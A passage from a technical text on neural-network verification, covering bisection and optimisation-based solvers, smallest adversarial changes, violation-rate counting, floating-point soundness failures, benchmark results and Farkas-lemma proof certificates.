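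This shortcut fails for "or", where the new output is the largest of the numbers. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is "x > −0.5 or −x > −0.5". Minimising x + 0.5 and −x + 0.5 separately gives −0.5 for both, which wrongly suggests that the property fails, because the first reaches −0.5 at x = −1 and the second at x = 1. The larger of the two at any input is |x| + 0.5, which is smallest at x = 0, so the margin is 0.5 and the property holds.

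Margins are comparable only when the outputs have the same scale. Doubling all the scores of an image classifier doubles its margin without changing any label.

### Finding the minimum by bisection

Bisection finds a minimum using a solver that can only answer yes or no. In the running example, interval arithmetic put y between −8 and 0, so the minimum lies in that bracket. Each query checks whether y can be at or below the midpoint. If the answer is SAT, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the bracket; if it is UNSAT, the new lower end.

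| Query | Constraint | Answer | New bracket | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y ≤ −4 | SAT | −8 to −4 | 4 |
| 2 | y ≤ −6 | UNSAT | −6 to −4 | 2 |
| 3 | y ≤ −5 | UNSAT | −5 to −4 | 1 |
| 4 | y ≤ −4.5 | UNSAT | −4.5 to −4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | y ≤ −4.25 | UNSAT | −4.25 to −4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | y ≤ −4.125 | UNSAT | −4.125 to −4 | 0.125 |
| 7 | y ≤ −4.0625 | UNSAT | −4.0625 to −4 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | y ≤ −4.03125 | UNSAT | −4.03125 to −4 | 0.03125 |
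| 9 | y ≤ −4.015625 | UNSAT | −4.015625 to −4 | 0.015625 |
| 10 | y ≤ −4.0078125 | UNSAT | −4.0078125 to −4 | 0.0078125 |

Ten queries bring the width below 0.01, because 8/2¹⁰ is about 0.0078. Bringing it below one millionth would take 23 queries. The third query is the original verification problem.

A SAT answer can narrow the bracket by more than half, because it comes with an input at which the network's output may be well below the threshold. If the query y ≤ −2 returned x₁ = x₂ = 2, where y = −4, the upper end could move to −4.

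Counting queries underestimates the work bisection takes, because queries near the minimum are the hardest. With interval propagation, refuting y ≤ −5 took one sweep and refuting y ≤ −4.001 took six. In a search with branching, a threshold closer to the minimum leaves more cases open. Successive queries also repeat much of the work unless the solver can reuse what it learned earlier.

### Thresholds at the minimum

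The threshold in the table's first query, y ≤ −4, is exactly the minimum of y, so the answer in exact arithmetic is SAT. But numerical solvers usually accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, often about 0.000001. With that tolerance, a solver could set both inputs to 2.000001, which gives y = −4.000002, and return SAT even for y ≤ −4.000003. Rounding can cause the opposite mistake. If a solver's lower bound on y comes out at −3.9999999, it will return UNSAT for y ≤ −4.

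Neither verdict is very reliable when the threshold is within a few tolerances of the minimum, so bisection should stop before its bracket gets that narrow. The final bracket width in the table, 0.0078, is several thousand times the tolerance.

When the bound equals the minimum of y, here −4, it matters whether the inequality is strict. The claim y > −4 is false, so its negation, y ≤ −4, is SAT. The claim y ≥ −4 is true, so its negation, y < −4, is UNSAT. A solver without strict inequalities has to use y ≤ −4 for both claims, and it returns SAT even though y ≥ −4 is true. The query can instead use y ≤ −4.0001. An UNSAT answer then proves y > −4.0001, which is slightly weaker than y ≥ −4 but usually good enough.

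Published definitions sometimes blur this distinction. In their 2017 paper, Bunel and colleagues wrote the property with ≥ but treated an output exactly on the threshold as a counterexample. Their 2020 version uses >, which removes the inconsistency.

### Optimisers that only have to decide

An optimiser can also answer a yes-or-no question. As it searches through cases, it tracks the lowest output found so far by running the network, which is an upper bound on the minimum, and the smallest lower bound among the cases still open. The difference between these two numbers is the optimality gap, and full optimisation continues until the gap is close to zero.

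To decide whether the new output is always positive, the optimiser can stop much earlier. The property holds once the lower bound rises above zero, and it fails once the search finds an input whose output is zero or less. Bunel and colleagues get this behaviour by starting the upper bound at 0 instead of infinity, so the search discards every case whose lower bound is positive.

In the running example, splitting the input square into quarters took seven cases and gave the exact minimum, −4. Proving y > −7 takes only three cases, because halving the interval for x₁ already raises the lower bound to −6. Disproving y > −1 requires no split, because running the network on x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 gives −2, and the optimiser can stop without finding the minimum.

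Early stopping saves the most computation when the margin is far from zero in either direction. If the margin is near zero, the optimiser has to narrow the gap between its bounds almost completely before it can stop, so answering the yes-or-no question takes nearly as much computation as finding the minimum.

An optimiser that stops with a gap between the best value it found and its lower bound usually reports the best value as the minimum, but only the lower bound can prove a property. For example, if the property requires a positive minimum, a reported minimum of 0.002 with a lower bound of −0.003 leaves it undecided.

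### Optimising in one search or many

Strong and colleagues compared three ways of finding an optimum:

- MIPVerify encodes the network and the objective as a mixed-integer program and passes it to a general solver.
- MarabouBin uses bisection and calls the verifier Marabou for each query, until the bracket is narrower than 0.0001.
- MarabouOpt is a modified version of Marabou that finds the optimum in a single search.

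Marabou normally stops at the first counterexample, but MarabouOpt records the objective's value at that point and keeps searching for a better value. For each case in the search, it relaxes the ReLUs not yet fixed and solves a linear program. If the objective is being maximised, the linear program's optimal value is an upper bound for that case. MarabouOpt discards the case if this bound is below the best value found so far. If the linear program's solution satisfies all the ReLUs, it corresponds to a real input and is the optimum for that case. Otherwise, MarabouOpt splits on another ReLU.

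The example starts with an upper bound of 20. Fixing one ReLU as active or inactive gives two cases, one with a bound of 17 and one with no solution. Splitting the case with a bound of 17 gives two more, with bounds of 9 and 7. The solution with value 9 satisfies every ReLU, so the network can reach 9. The remaining case cannot exceed 7, so 9 is the maximum.

They tested the three methods on 785 problems, with a two-hour limit on each. The problems involved the ACAS Xu networks, classifiers of handwritten digits, and small networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The table shows how many each method solved.

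| Problem | Total | MIPVerify | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to a digit image | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| Smallest change to one ACAS Xu input | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Largest output, taxiway networks | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Largest output difference, ACAS Xu | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| All | 785 | 469 | 354 | 411 |

A single search solved more problems than bisection on three of the four sets, and it was faster on most problems that both methods solved. On the fourth set, the digit images, bisection solved twice as many. Strong and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that bisection's first query covers only half of the largest permitted change, so its bounds on each neuron are tighter than those MarabouOpt starts with, which cover the whole region.

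The mixed-integer solver, MIPVerify, did best overall. It solved 86 problems that no other method solved, while MarabouOpt alone solved 36 and MarabouBin alone solved three. All the methods failed on another 263, although no network had more than 800 ReLUs. The results predate most of the progress in running bound propagation on graphics processors, so they are better evidence about the three designs than about what solvers can do now.

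Optimisation can take less computation than a yes-or-no check. Some verifiers compute the exact set of outputs that a network can produce, as a union of k convex pieces. Strong and colleagues point out that checking a property made of m linear inequalities then requires solving k × m linear programs, while maximising a linear objective requires only k.

### The worst output and the smallest change

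The problems in the table involve two different optima, which are easy to confuse:

- The worst output is the minimum of the network's output over a fixed input region.
- The smallest change is the minimum distance from a given input to one that breaks the property.

In the running example with the property y > −3 and the starting point x₁ = x₂ = 0, suppose each input can change by at most r, with r no greater than 2. The worst output is then −2r, so the property first fails at r = 1.5, where both inputs are 1.5. If distance is instead the sum of the changes to both inputs, the smallest change that violates the property is 3. The worst output over the original square is −4 under either measure.

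A network can stay correct farther from the starting input than another network does, yet have a lower worst-case output. Suppose the input x starts at 0 and can range from −2 to 2, and the property requires a positive output. A network that computes 1 − |x| first fails at a distance of 1 from the start, and its worst output is −1. A network that computes 6 − 4|x| first fails at a distance of 1.5, but its worst output is −2.

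Bisection can also find the smallest change. At each step, the solver checks whether a counterexample exists within distance r. This works because any counterexample within r is also within every larger distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early use of a satisfiability solver for this purpose, following a procedure from the original Reluplex paper.

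They chose ten images of handwritten digits and looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign each of the nine wrong labels. That gave 90 problems for each network and distance measure. A gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely, supplied the first counterexample. The bracket initially ran from 0 to that counterexample's distance from the original image. Reluplex queries then narrowed it to less than 0.001, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1.

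The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, yet Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 problems when the distance was the largest change to any pixel. On those, the smallest change averaged 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the attack. When the distance was the sum of all pixel changes, Reluplex finished only six. That version needs an absolute value for each of the 784 pixels, which Carlini and colleagues wrote as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, adding one ReLU per pixel.

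They used the same method to evaluate a defence. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. For the 35 problems that Reluplex finished both with and without this defence, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The smallest change fell in seven of the 35 problems, by an average of 12.8 per cent.

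Unlike the result of an ordinary robustness test, this one doesn't depend on the strength of a particular attack. But it applies only to those 35 problems, which are probably not typical. On the undefended network, the attack needed an average change of 0.063 over all 90 problems, but only 0.042 on those that Reluplex finished. This suggests that Reluplex tended to finish when a counterexample was close to the original input and to time out when it was far away.

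Timeouts can also affect the distances a search reports. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) looks for the largest verified change by doubling the distance and then bisecting. The distances it tries depend on which queries the solver finishes in time, so two solvers can produce different brackets for the same network and image. It is safer to report three ranges of distances: those with a proof, those with a counterexample, and those in between, where the answer is unknown.

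### What attacks and relaxations prove

Attacks and relaxations bound an optimum from opposite sides. Attacks search for inputs with low outputs, and any output the network produces is an upper bound on its minimum. The minimum of a relaxation is a lower bound, because the relaxation keeps every solution of the original problem.

A counterexample gives an upper bound on the smallest change, because the nearest counterexample cannot be farther away. A proof that no counterexample lies within distance r gives r as a lower bound. Relaxations can provide such proofs without search, but the distances they prove are often smaller than the true minimum.

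A failed attack does not prove that the problem is UNSAT. Bunel and colleagues stress that verification has to show that no counterexample can exist, "not simply that none could be found". In the running example, an attack that starts at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 can follow the gradient down from y = −1.5 to the minimum of −4. An attack that starts at the centre of the square may never move. Both weighted sums are 0 there, and many software libraries treat the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, so the computed gradient is zero. The attack would then report a worst output of 0, and the false claim y > −3 would appear to hold.

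Attacks can be far from the optimum on real networks too. Carlini and colleagues found many cases where the true smallest change was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the one the attack found. The attack had settled in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It found the right answer when it started slightly closer to the true solution, but random starting steps helped little. Strong and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods with exact optima. Most results were close to the optimum and some were far off, but the methods typically took less than half a second.

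A relaxation can fail to prove a true property because its bound is too loose, so a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes branching as the remedy for loose bounds.

### Certifying an optimum

Certifying an optimum requires an upper bound and a lower bound that are equal. In the running example, the claimed minimum is −4. The input x₁ = x₂ = 2 is a witness for the upper bound, since its output is −4. The lower bound requires a proof that y < −4 is UNSAT. Here the triangle relaxation proves this in one line by showing that a + b ≤ 4.

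Certifying the final bracket in the bisection table requires only two of its ten answers. SAT at −4 shows that the minimum is no higher than −4, and UNSAT at −4.0078125 shows that the minimum is above −4.0078125. The other eight UNSAT answers follow from that one. Similarly, certifying that r is the smallest change requires a counterexample at distance r and a proof that none is closer.

The witness is easy to check, but the UNSAT result needs its own certificate. Without one, a reader has to trust the solver's result that no lower output exists.

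### The share of inputs that fail

Neither the verdict nor the worst output measures how common failures are. In the running example, the property y > −3 fails on 6.25 per cent of the square, in the two corners where x₁ + x₂ is at least 3 or at most −3. The property y > −3.9 fails on only 0.0625 per cent. Yet both queries are SAT, and the worst output is −4 in both cases.

Solution counting asks how many assignments solve a constraint problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, apply it to networks and define the violation rate as the share of the input region that breaks the property. Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier:

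1. Ask whether the region contains an input that breaks the property. If not, its violation rate is 0.
2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If not, its violation rate is 1.
3. If it contains both kinds, split it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.
4. Add up the sizes of all the pieces whose violation rate is 1.

With real-valued inputs, this may never finish. In the running example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 3 is diagonal, so some boxes will always contain inputs on both sides of it. Marzari and colleagues therefore treat the inputs as points on a fine grid. With two decimal places, a square with sides from 0 to 1 has 101² = 10,201 points. In their example, 8,951 of these points (87.7 per cent) break the property.

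The counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula. Exact counting took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the region into two parts with about the same number of failures and keeps one at random. When the remaining part is small enough, it counts the failures there exactly and scales the count up to the whole region. It then reduces the estimate slightly, so that each run has a small but guaranteed chance of not overestimating. The lowest result of 350 runs is a valid lower bound on the number of failures with a probability of at least 99.2 per cent. Applying the method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

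CountingProVe took about four hours on each of five ACAS Xu networks that violate the same property, and returned intervals for the violation rate such as 2.35 to 5.22 per cent. Marzari and colleagues suggest using violation rates to choose the safest of several networks, but these intervals are too wide for that, because all five contain the range from 2.35 to 3.43 per cent.

Random sampling would be more precise here. If about 3 per cent of inputs fail, 10,000 uniform samples give a 99 per cent confidence interval less than one percentage point wide, and running a network of this size 10,000 times takes very little time. But like any testing, sampling can miss very rare failures.

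A violation rate is the probability of failure only if every input in the region is equally likely. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) allows other distributions and checks whether the property holds with at least a given probability. It splits on ReLUs and uses linear bounds on the output to bound the probability from below and above in each case. It then adds up the bounds across cases and stops when the total lower bound reaches the required probability or the total upper bound falls below it.

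The running example shows how a split helps. Let the inputs be uniform over the square and the property be y > −3. Before any split, the relaxation only shows that y lies between −4 and 0, so the probability that the property holds could be anything from 0 to 1. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ fixes both ReLUs. Each case then contributes exactly 0.46875, for a total of 0.9375, which meets a threshold of 0.9 but not 0.95.

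Wang and Tsiotras tested the method on problems based on VNN-COMP 2025, with normally distributed noise added to each input, a required probability of 0.95 and a time limit of two minutes. They compared it with the method from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which splits the inputs instead of the ReLUs. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, splitting the inputs settled 92 per cent of the problems and splitting the ReLUs settled 48 per cent. On a set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, splitting the inputs settled 7 per cent and splitting the ReLUs settled 57 per cent. In ordinary verification too, splitting the inputs works better when there are few of them, and splitting the ReLUs works better when there are many inputs.

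The bounds in BaB-prob are exact guarantees in theory, but in the experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by random sampling because calculating them exactly would have taken too long. The reported answers are therefore statistical, with a confidence above 99.99 per cent on nearly all the problems.

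## How a verdict can be wrong: rounding, deployment and software errors

The verdicts and margins so far describe networks that compute with real numbers, but computers only approximate that arithmetic. Most networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation to fit. Most solvers round in the same way. A verdict can therefore be wrong for three different reasons:

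- Rounding inside the solver produces the wrong answer about the real-valued network.
- The answer is right for the real-valued network, but the deployed network gives different outputs.
- The solver's code contains a bug.

Exact arithmetic in the solver would remove its rounding errors. The deployed network would still round, though, and any bugs would remain.

### How the order of addition changes a result

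Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a neuron adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The true sum is 101, and the property requires a sum above 100.5.

If the computer adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. The next two additions also round back to 100, so the property fails. If the computer adds the three small numbers first, they sum to exactly 1, so the total is 101 and the property holds.

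The 32-bit format that most networks use keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. The 64-bit format has the same problem at about 9 × 10¹⁵. Trained networks seldom add numbers of such different sizes, but smaller rounding errors occur in nearly every long sum.

An ONNX file doesn't necessarily fix the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that the order depends on factors such as the hardware, the memory size, the software libraries and the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes at once). When many processors add in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

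Rounding can also break a property that is true of the exact formula. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but Manino and colleagues show that the 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at x ≈ 15.0000029, because the addition in the denominator rounds up.

### Outward rounding and its cost

A solver can guard against its own rounding errors by computing an interval for every result, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. In the three-digit example, the solver adds from left to right and computes 100 + 0.4 as [100, 101]. The remaining additions widen this to [100, 102] and then [100, 103], which contains the true sum, 101. The solver can no longer prove that the sum is above 100.5, but it will not "prove" anything false about the exact sum.

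This protection slows verification because processors normally round to the nearest number, and switching between rounding modes is slow. The verifier PyRAT runs slowly on an ordinary processor with sound rounding, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to this switching. PyRAT's version for graphics processors is faster, but it loses the guarantee because it relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library in which programs can't choose the rounding direction.

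A verifier also proves fewer properties with the wider intervals. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports tests on five image classifiers of GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding on graphics processors. With 32-bit numbers, the version GPUPoly's developers distribute proved almost nothing on four of the classifiers.

### When the solver rounds wrongly

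Mixed-integer solvers usually rely on tolerances instead of outward rounding. Suppose a solver treats any value within 0.00001 of an integer as that integer, and a ReLU's bounds are so loose that its encoding contains the constraint a ≤ 1,000,000z. The solver can then set z to 0.00001, treat it as 0, and still let a reach 10 where the real ReLU outputs 0. Tight bounds on each neuron reduce this risk.

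Running the network will expose a false solution of this type. A lower bound that comes out slightly too high is more dangerous, because the solver can then discard a case that contains a real counterexample and produce a false proof.

An attacker could exploit such errors deliberately. In 2020, Jia and Rinard published an attack on verified networks that used floating-point error. According to Szász and colleagues, it works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network with hidden behaviour that a verifier would miss because of numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. When Szász and colleagues later tested a range of older and newer tools on that network, three of the eight configurations that produced a result missed the behaviour, which the researchers attribute to those tools' use of optimisation. The other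 five, which rely on bound propagation, detected it.

Errors also occur when no one is trying to cause them, though they can be tiny. Tsao and Talbot gave the mixed-integer solver Gurobi a system of trigonometric equations in six angles, unrelated to neural networks, and compared its solution with those of IBEX, a solver that uses outward-rounded intervals. Three of Gurobi's six angles fell outside the intervals of IBEX's closest solution, but by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error that small would change a verdict only if the worst output were extremely close to the threshold.

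### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

A solver can account correctly for its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove this using only sums. In the three-digit example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first never has to round, so it gets the interval [101, 101] and correctly proves that the exact sum is above 100.5. But a deployed network that starts with 100 and then adds the small numbers returns 100, which is below 100.5.

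Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if it follows the same order of operations in the same number format. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs to find the order that gives the lowest result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard. Methods based on linear bounds, such as CROWN, have the same weakness, because on a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

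Szász and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in a classifier of handwritten digits. Under one kind of arithmetic the behaviour stayed inactive and accuracy was 98.11 per cent, but under another it became active and accuracy fell to 0.11 per cent. For one such network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, increasing the batch size from one image to ten was enough to raise accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent.

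They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images.

| What activates the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, because none of the methods guarantees detection. The hardest version did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still account for it.

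All of these networks were built to deceive, so the results show little about how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network. Murray provides some evidence on that, using a certifier that bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an image as robust if the winning score exceeds every other score by more than the greatest possible change within the permitted distance. The certifier computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network doesn't round.

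For each of three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found inputs that the certifier had wrongly declared robust. However, the permitted distances in these cases were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the usual 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks. At the usual distances, a search around the certified test images found no counterexample among images with 8-bit pixels.

Murray then altered the networks so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in practice. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The search now found counterexamples for 24 of 9,549 certified images of digits and for 7.9 per cent of the certified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It may have missed others. A user who receives a network from someone else therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than a user who trained the network themselves.

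One remedy is to bound how much rounding can change the outputs anywhere in the input region, and to require the property to hold in real arithmetic by a larger margin. In the running example, y > −5 holds with a margin of 1 and 32-bit rounding changes y by less than one millionth, so the property also holds for the network run in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's new certifier adds a bound of this kind to its check. The extra requirement worsened the results only slightly on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss.

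Szász and colleagues consider keeping the deployment environment constant. If the network always runs with the same order of operations, precision and rounding, a verifier can follow those steps exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and makes rounding errors easier to bound. They do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment.

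### Bugs and benchmarks with known answers

Comparing solvers with each other finds a bug only when they disagree, so it can't detect an error when every solver misses the same counterexample. Some benchmarks avoid this by using questions whose answers their designers know in advance.

Every instance in SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team contributed to VNN-COMP 2025, has a hidden counterexample and is therefore SAT. According to Kaulen and colleagues, an UNSAT answer probably indicates a bug. The designers made the counterexamples hard for gradient attacks to find, so a verifier can't rely on its attack stage to get the right answer. A solver that times out on every instance would still pass, so the benchmark can reveal false proofs but can't measure how well a solver finds valid ones.

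NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark by Manino and colleagues that includes SAT ReLU problems, tests a different type of tool, the general software verifier. These verifiers analyse a C program, including its floating-point operations, so in principle they can check the code that will run. The benchmark's 912 programs range from single activation functions to whole networks, and 450 are safe and 462 unsafe. For some programs, the designers established the answer by trying every possible 32-bit input.

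Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers on all 912 programs, with 15 minutes for each. About 11 per cent of the 7,296 results were correct, 3 per cent were incorrect, and the rest were inconclusive. The 3 per cent figure understates how unreliable the tools were, because most runs gave no definite answer. Of the 1,018 definite answers, 225, or 22 per cent, were wrong.

Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms about safe programs. Many of these involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code from a standard library, false alarms from the verifiers CBMC and Pinaka almost disappeared on the affected programs. But two others, CPAChecker and PeSCo, answered more questions and got most of them wrong.

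The remaining ten wrong answers were false proofs, all from PeSCo and all on SAT ReLU networks. PeSCo declared 34 programs safe in total, so nearly a third of its proofs were false.

The benchmark's first version had already exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, a verifier that Manino and colleagues help to develop. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC declared many more programs safe than earlier ones had, but many of the answers were wrong because of a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. After the developers learned of the problem, the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. A good result for one version of a tool may not hold for the next, however. The 2025 version solved more programs than the 2024 one but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave none but solved fewer.

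### JET and nine SAT ReLU problems

JET, a solver that Tsao and Talbot presented in July 2026, is meant to combine outward rounding with the speed of graphics processors. It extends Turbo, a solver for finite-domain problems, to real-valued variables. It uses the branch-and-prune search described earlier, testing the midpoint of each box of inputs and splitting the widest input interval. If a box shrinks to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision, JET sets it aside. It returns UNSAT only if it has ruled out every box, and "unknown" if it has found no counterexample but has set some boxes aside.

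Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four established verifiers on the nine SAT ReLU problems mentioned earlier. They turned off the attack stages that some tools use to look for counterexamples before the main search, so that the results would depend on the solvers.

| Solver | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
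| NeuralSAT, either processor | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either processor | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs, meaning UNSAT verdicts on satisfiable problems. α,β-CROWN had given no wrong answers on this benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025, where it used a mixed-integer solver and attacks. Tsao and Talbot instead ran its default branch-and-bound search without attacks. When an attack finds a counterexample first, the search doesn't run, so an error in the search can go unnoticed.

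Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding, but they did not test this separately. PyRAT's version with sound rounding timed out on both problems that its other version got wrong, so comparing the two doesn't show whether rounding was the cause. SAT ReLU problems are unusually sensitive to rounding. The query requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, but y₁ can't exceed 1 and y₂ can't fall below 0. Every solution therefore has y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 exactly, and even a tiny error in a bound can exclude it. A solver would make the same mistake without any rounding error if it treated a bound exactly on the threshold as proof that no solution exists.

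The sample is also far too small to estimate how often any of these tools is wrong. A solver that was wrong a third of the time would still have a 44 per cent chance of getting two out of two right, as JET did. Since both of JET's answers were SAT, the experiment didn't test whether its proofs of unsatisfiability are sound. The reason to trust those proofs is JET's design, but code that implements a sound design can still have bugs. IBEX, which also uses outward rounding, crashed on these problems, and Tsao and Talbot had to leave it out.

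### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

A counterexample is usually the easiest verdict to check, but rounding can make the result ambiguous. In VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers ran the network on the input from each reported counterexample using ONNX Runtime, a standard program. Some of these inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues say they had not encountered this problem in earlier competitions.

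They therefore counted the results twice. In the strict count, they accepted a counterexample only if its output broke the property on the evaluation machine. In the second, they also accepted counterexamples whose outputs came within 0.000001 of breaking it. The table gives the results for the main set of benchmarks.

| Tool | Incorrect, strict | Incorrect, with tolerance | UNSAT credited, strict | UNSAT credited, with tolerance |
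|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

The more lenient rule produced more incorrect results because the tolerance made it easier for a counterexample to count as valid, and any tool that had returned UNSAT on the same problem was then marked wrong. NeuralSAT, for instance, gained 12 incorrect results and lost 12 credited proofs. Each of the other four tools also gained as many incorrect results as it lost credited proofs, and no tool's number of SAT answers changed. SobolBox lost the most because it samples inputs and returns UNSAT when it finds no violation, which doesn't prove that none exists.

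Some of the proofs newly counted as incorrect may be right. Suppose a property requires y > 0, and the network's exact minimum is 0.0000005. The property holds, but with the tolerance, the input that gives this minimum counts as a counterexample. The strict count can make the opposite error and reject a counterexample that works on the machine where the network will run. Neither count gives the true number of false proofs, because both also miss false proofs for which no tool found a valid counterexample, and both include answers that lacked a required counterexample.

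Translating a network into code can also invalidate counterexamples. Manino and colleagues converted competition networks to C and re-ran the known counterexamples for 208 unsafe properties. For two properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version, so the researchers dropped both properties from the benchmark.

### Checks to run before relying on a verdict

The right checks depend on whether the answer is SAT or UNSAT. For a SAT answer:

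1. Run the input through the deployed program, with the precision, libraries, hardware and batch size that it will use in service. Discard any output values that the solver reported.
2. Measure how far the output is past the threshold. If it is within about 0.000001, repeat the run on a second machine and in 64-bit arithmetic. If the results disagree, record the property as too close to call, and don't report it as proved.

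For an UNSAT answer there is no input to run, so the checks have to test the solver and the gap between the real-valued network and the deployed one:

1. Prove something slightly stronger than necessary. If the requirement is y > −5, ask the solver to prove y > −4.99. The extra 0.01 protects against small errors in the solver and in the deployed network.
2. Compare the deployed network's outputs with a 64-bit version on many inputs and with several batch sizes. The differences should be far smaller than the extra 0.01. The largest difference found this way is only an observation, so a critical system needs a proved bound on the rounding error.
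3. Give the same version of the solver, with the same settings, some problems of similar size whose answers are known. Include satisfiable ones, and run them with the attack stage turned off, so that a false proof has a chance to show itself.
4. Repeat the query with a solver that works differently. Two solvers that call the same optimiser or the same numerical library may share its errors, so a second opinion from an interval solver is worth more than one from another tool built on Gurobi.

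## Proofs that another program can check

A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can run through the network to check it, but an UNSAT answer needs a proof, which can be exponentially long. Another kind of proof is unlikely to avoid this in general. Verification is NP-complete, so if every UNSAT answer had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Many UNSAT answers still have proofs of manageable size, and checking such a proof takes a much simpler program than finding it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) puts the size of verification tools at more than 20,000 lines of code. A checker may do little more than add up inequalities. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025), the approach works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong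 guarantees that the checker's code is correct.

### Farkas' lemma

If several linear inequalities are all written with ≤, we can multiply each by a nonnegative number and add the results. Every solution of the original inequalities also satisfies the sum. If the sum is 0 ≤ −1, the original inequalities have no solution.

Conversely, by Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution has multipliers that produce such a contradiction. The multipliers therefore serve as a certificate that no solution exists. In matrix form, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines a certificate for the system Av ≤ d as a vector λ with λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀd < 0.

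Four constraints are enough for the running example, with inputs in [−2, 2] and the property y > −5:

| Constraint | Origin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a − ½â ≤ 2 | upper line of the triangle relaxation for a | 1 |
| b − ½b̂ ≤ 2 | upper line of the triangle relaxation for b | 1 |
| â + b̂ = 0 | the equations for the two weighted sums | ½ |
| −a − b ≤ −5 | y = −a − b and the negated property | 1 |

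Multiplying and adding gives:

(a − ½â) + (b − ½b̂) + ½(â + b̂) + (−a − b) ≤ 2 + 2 + 0 − 5

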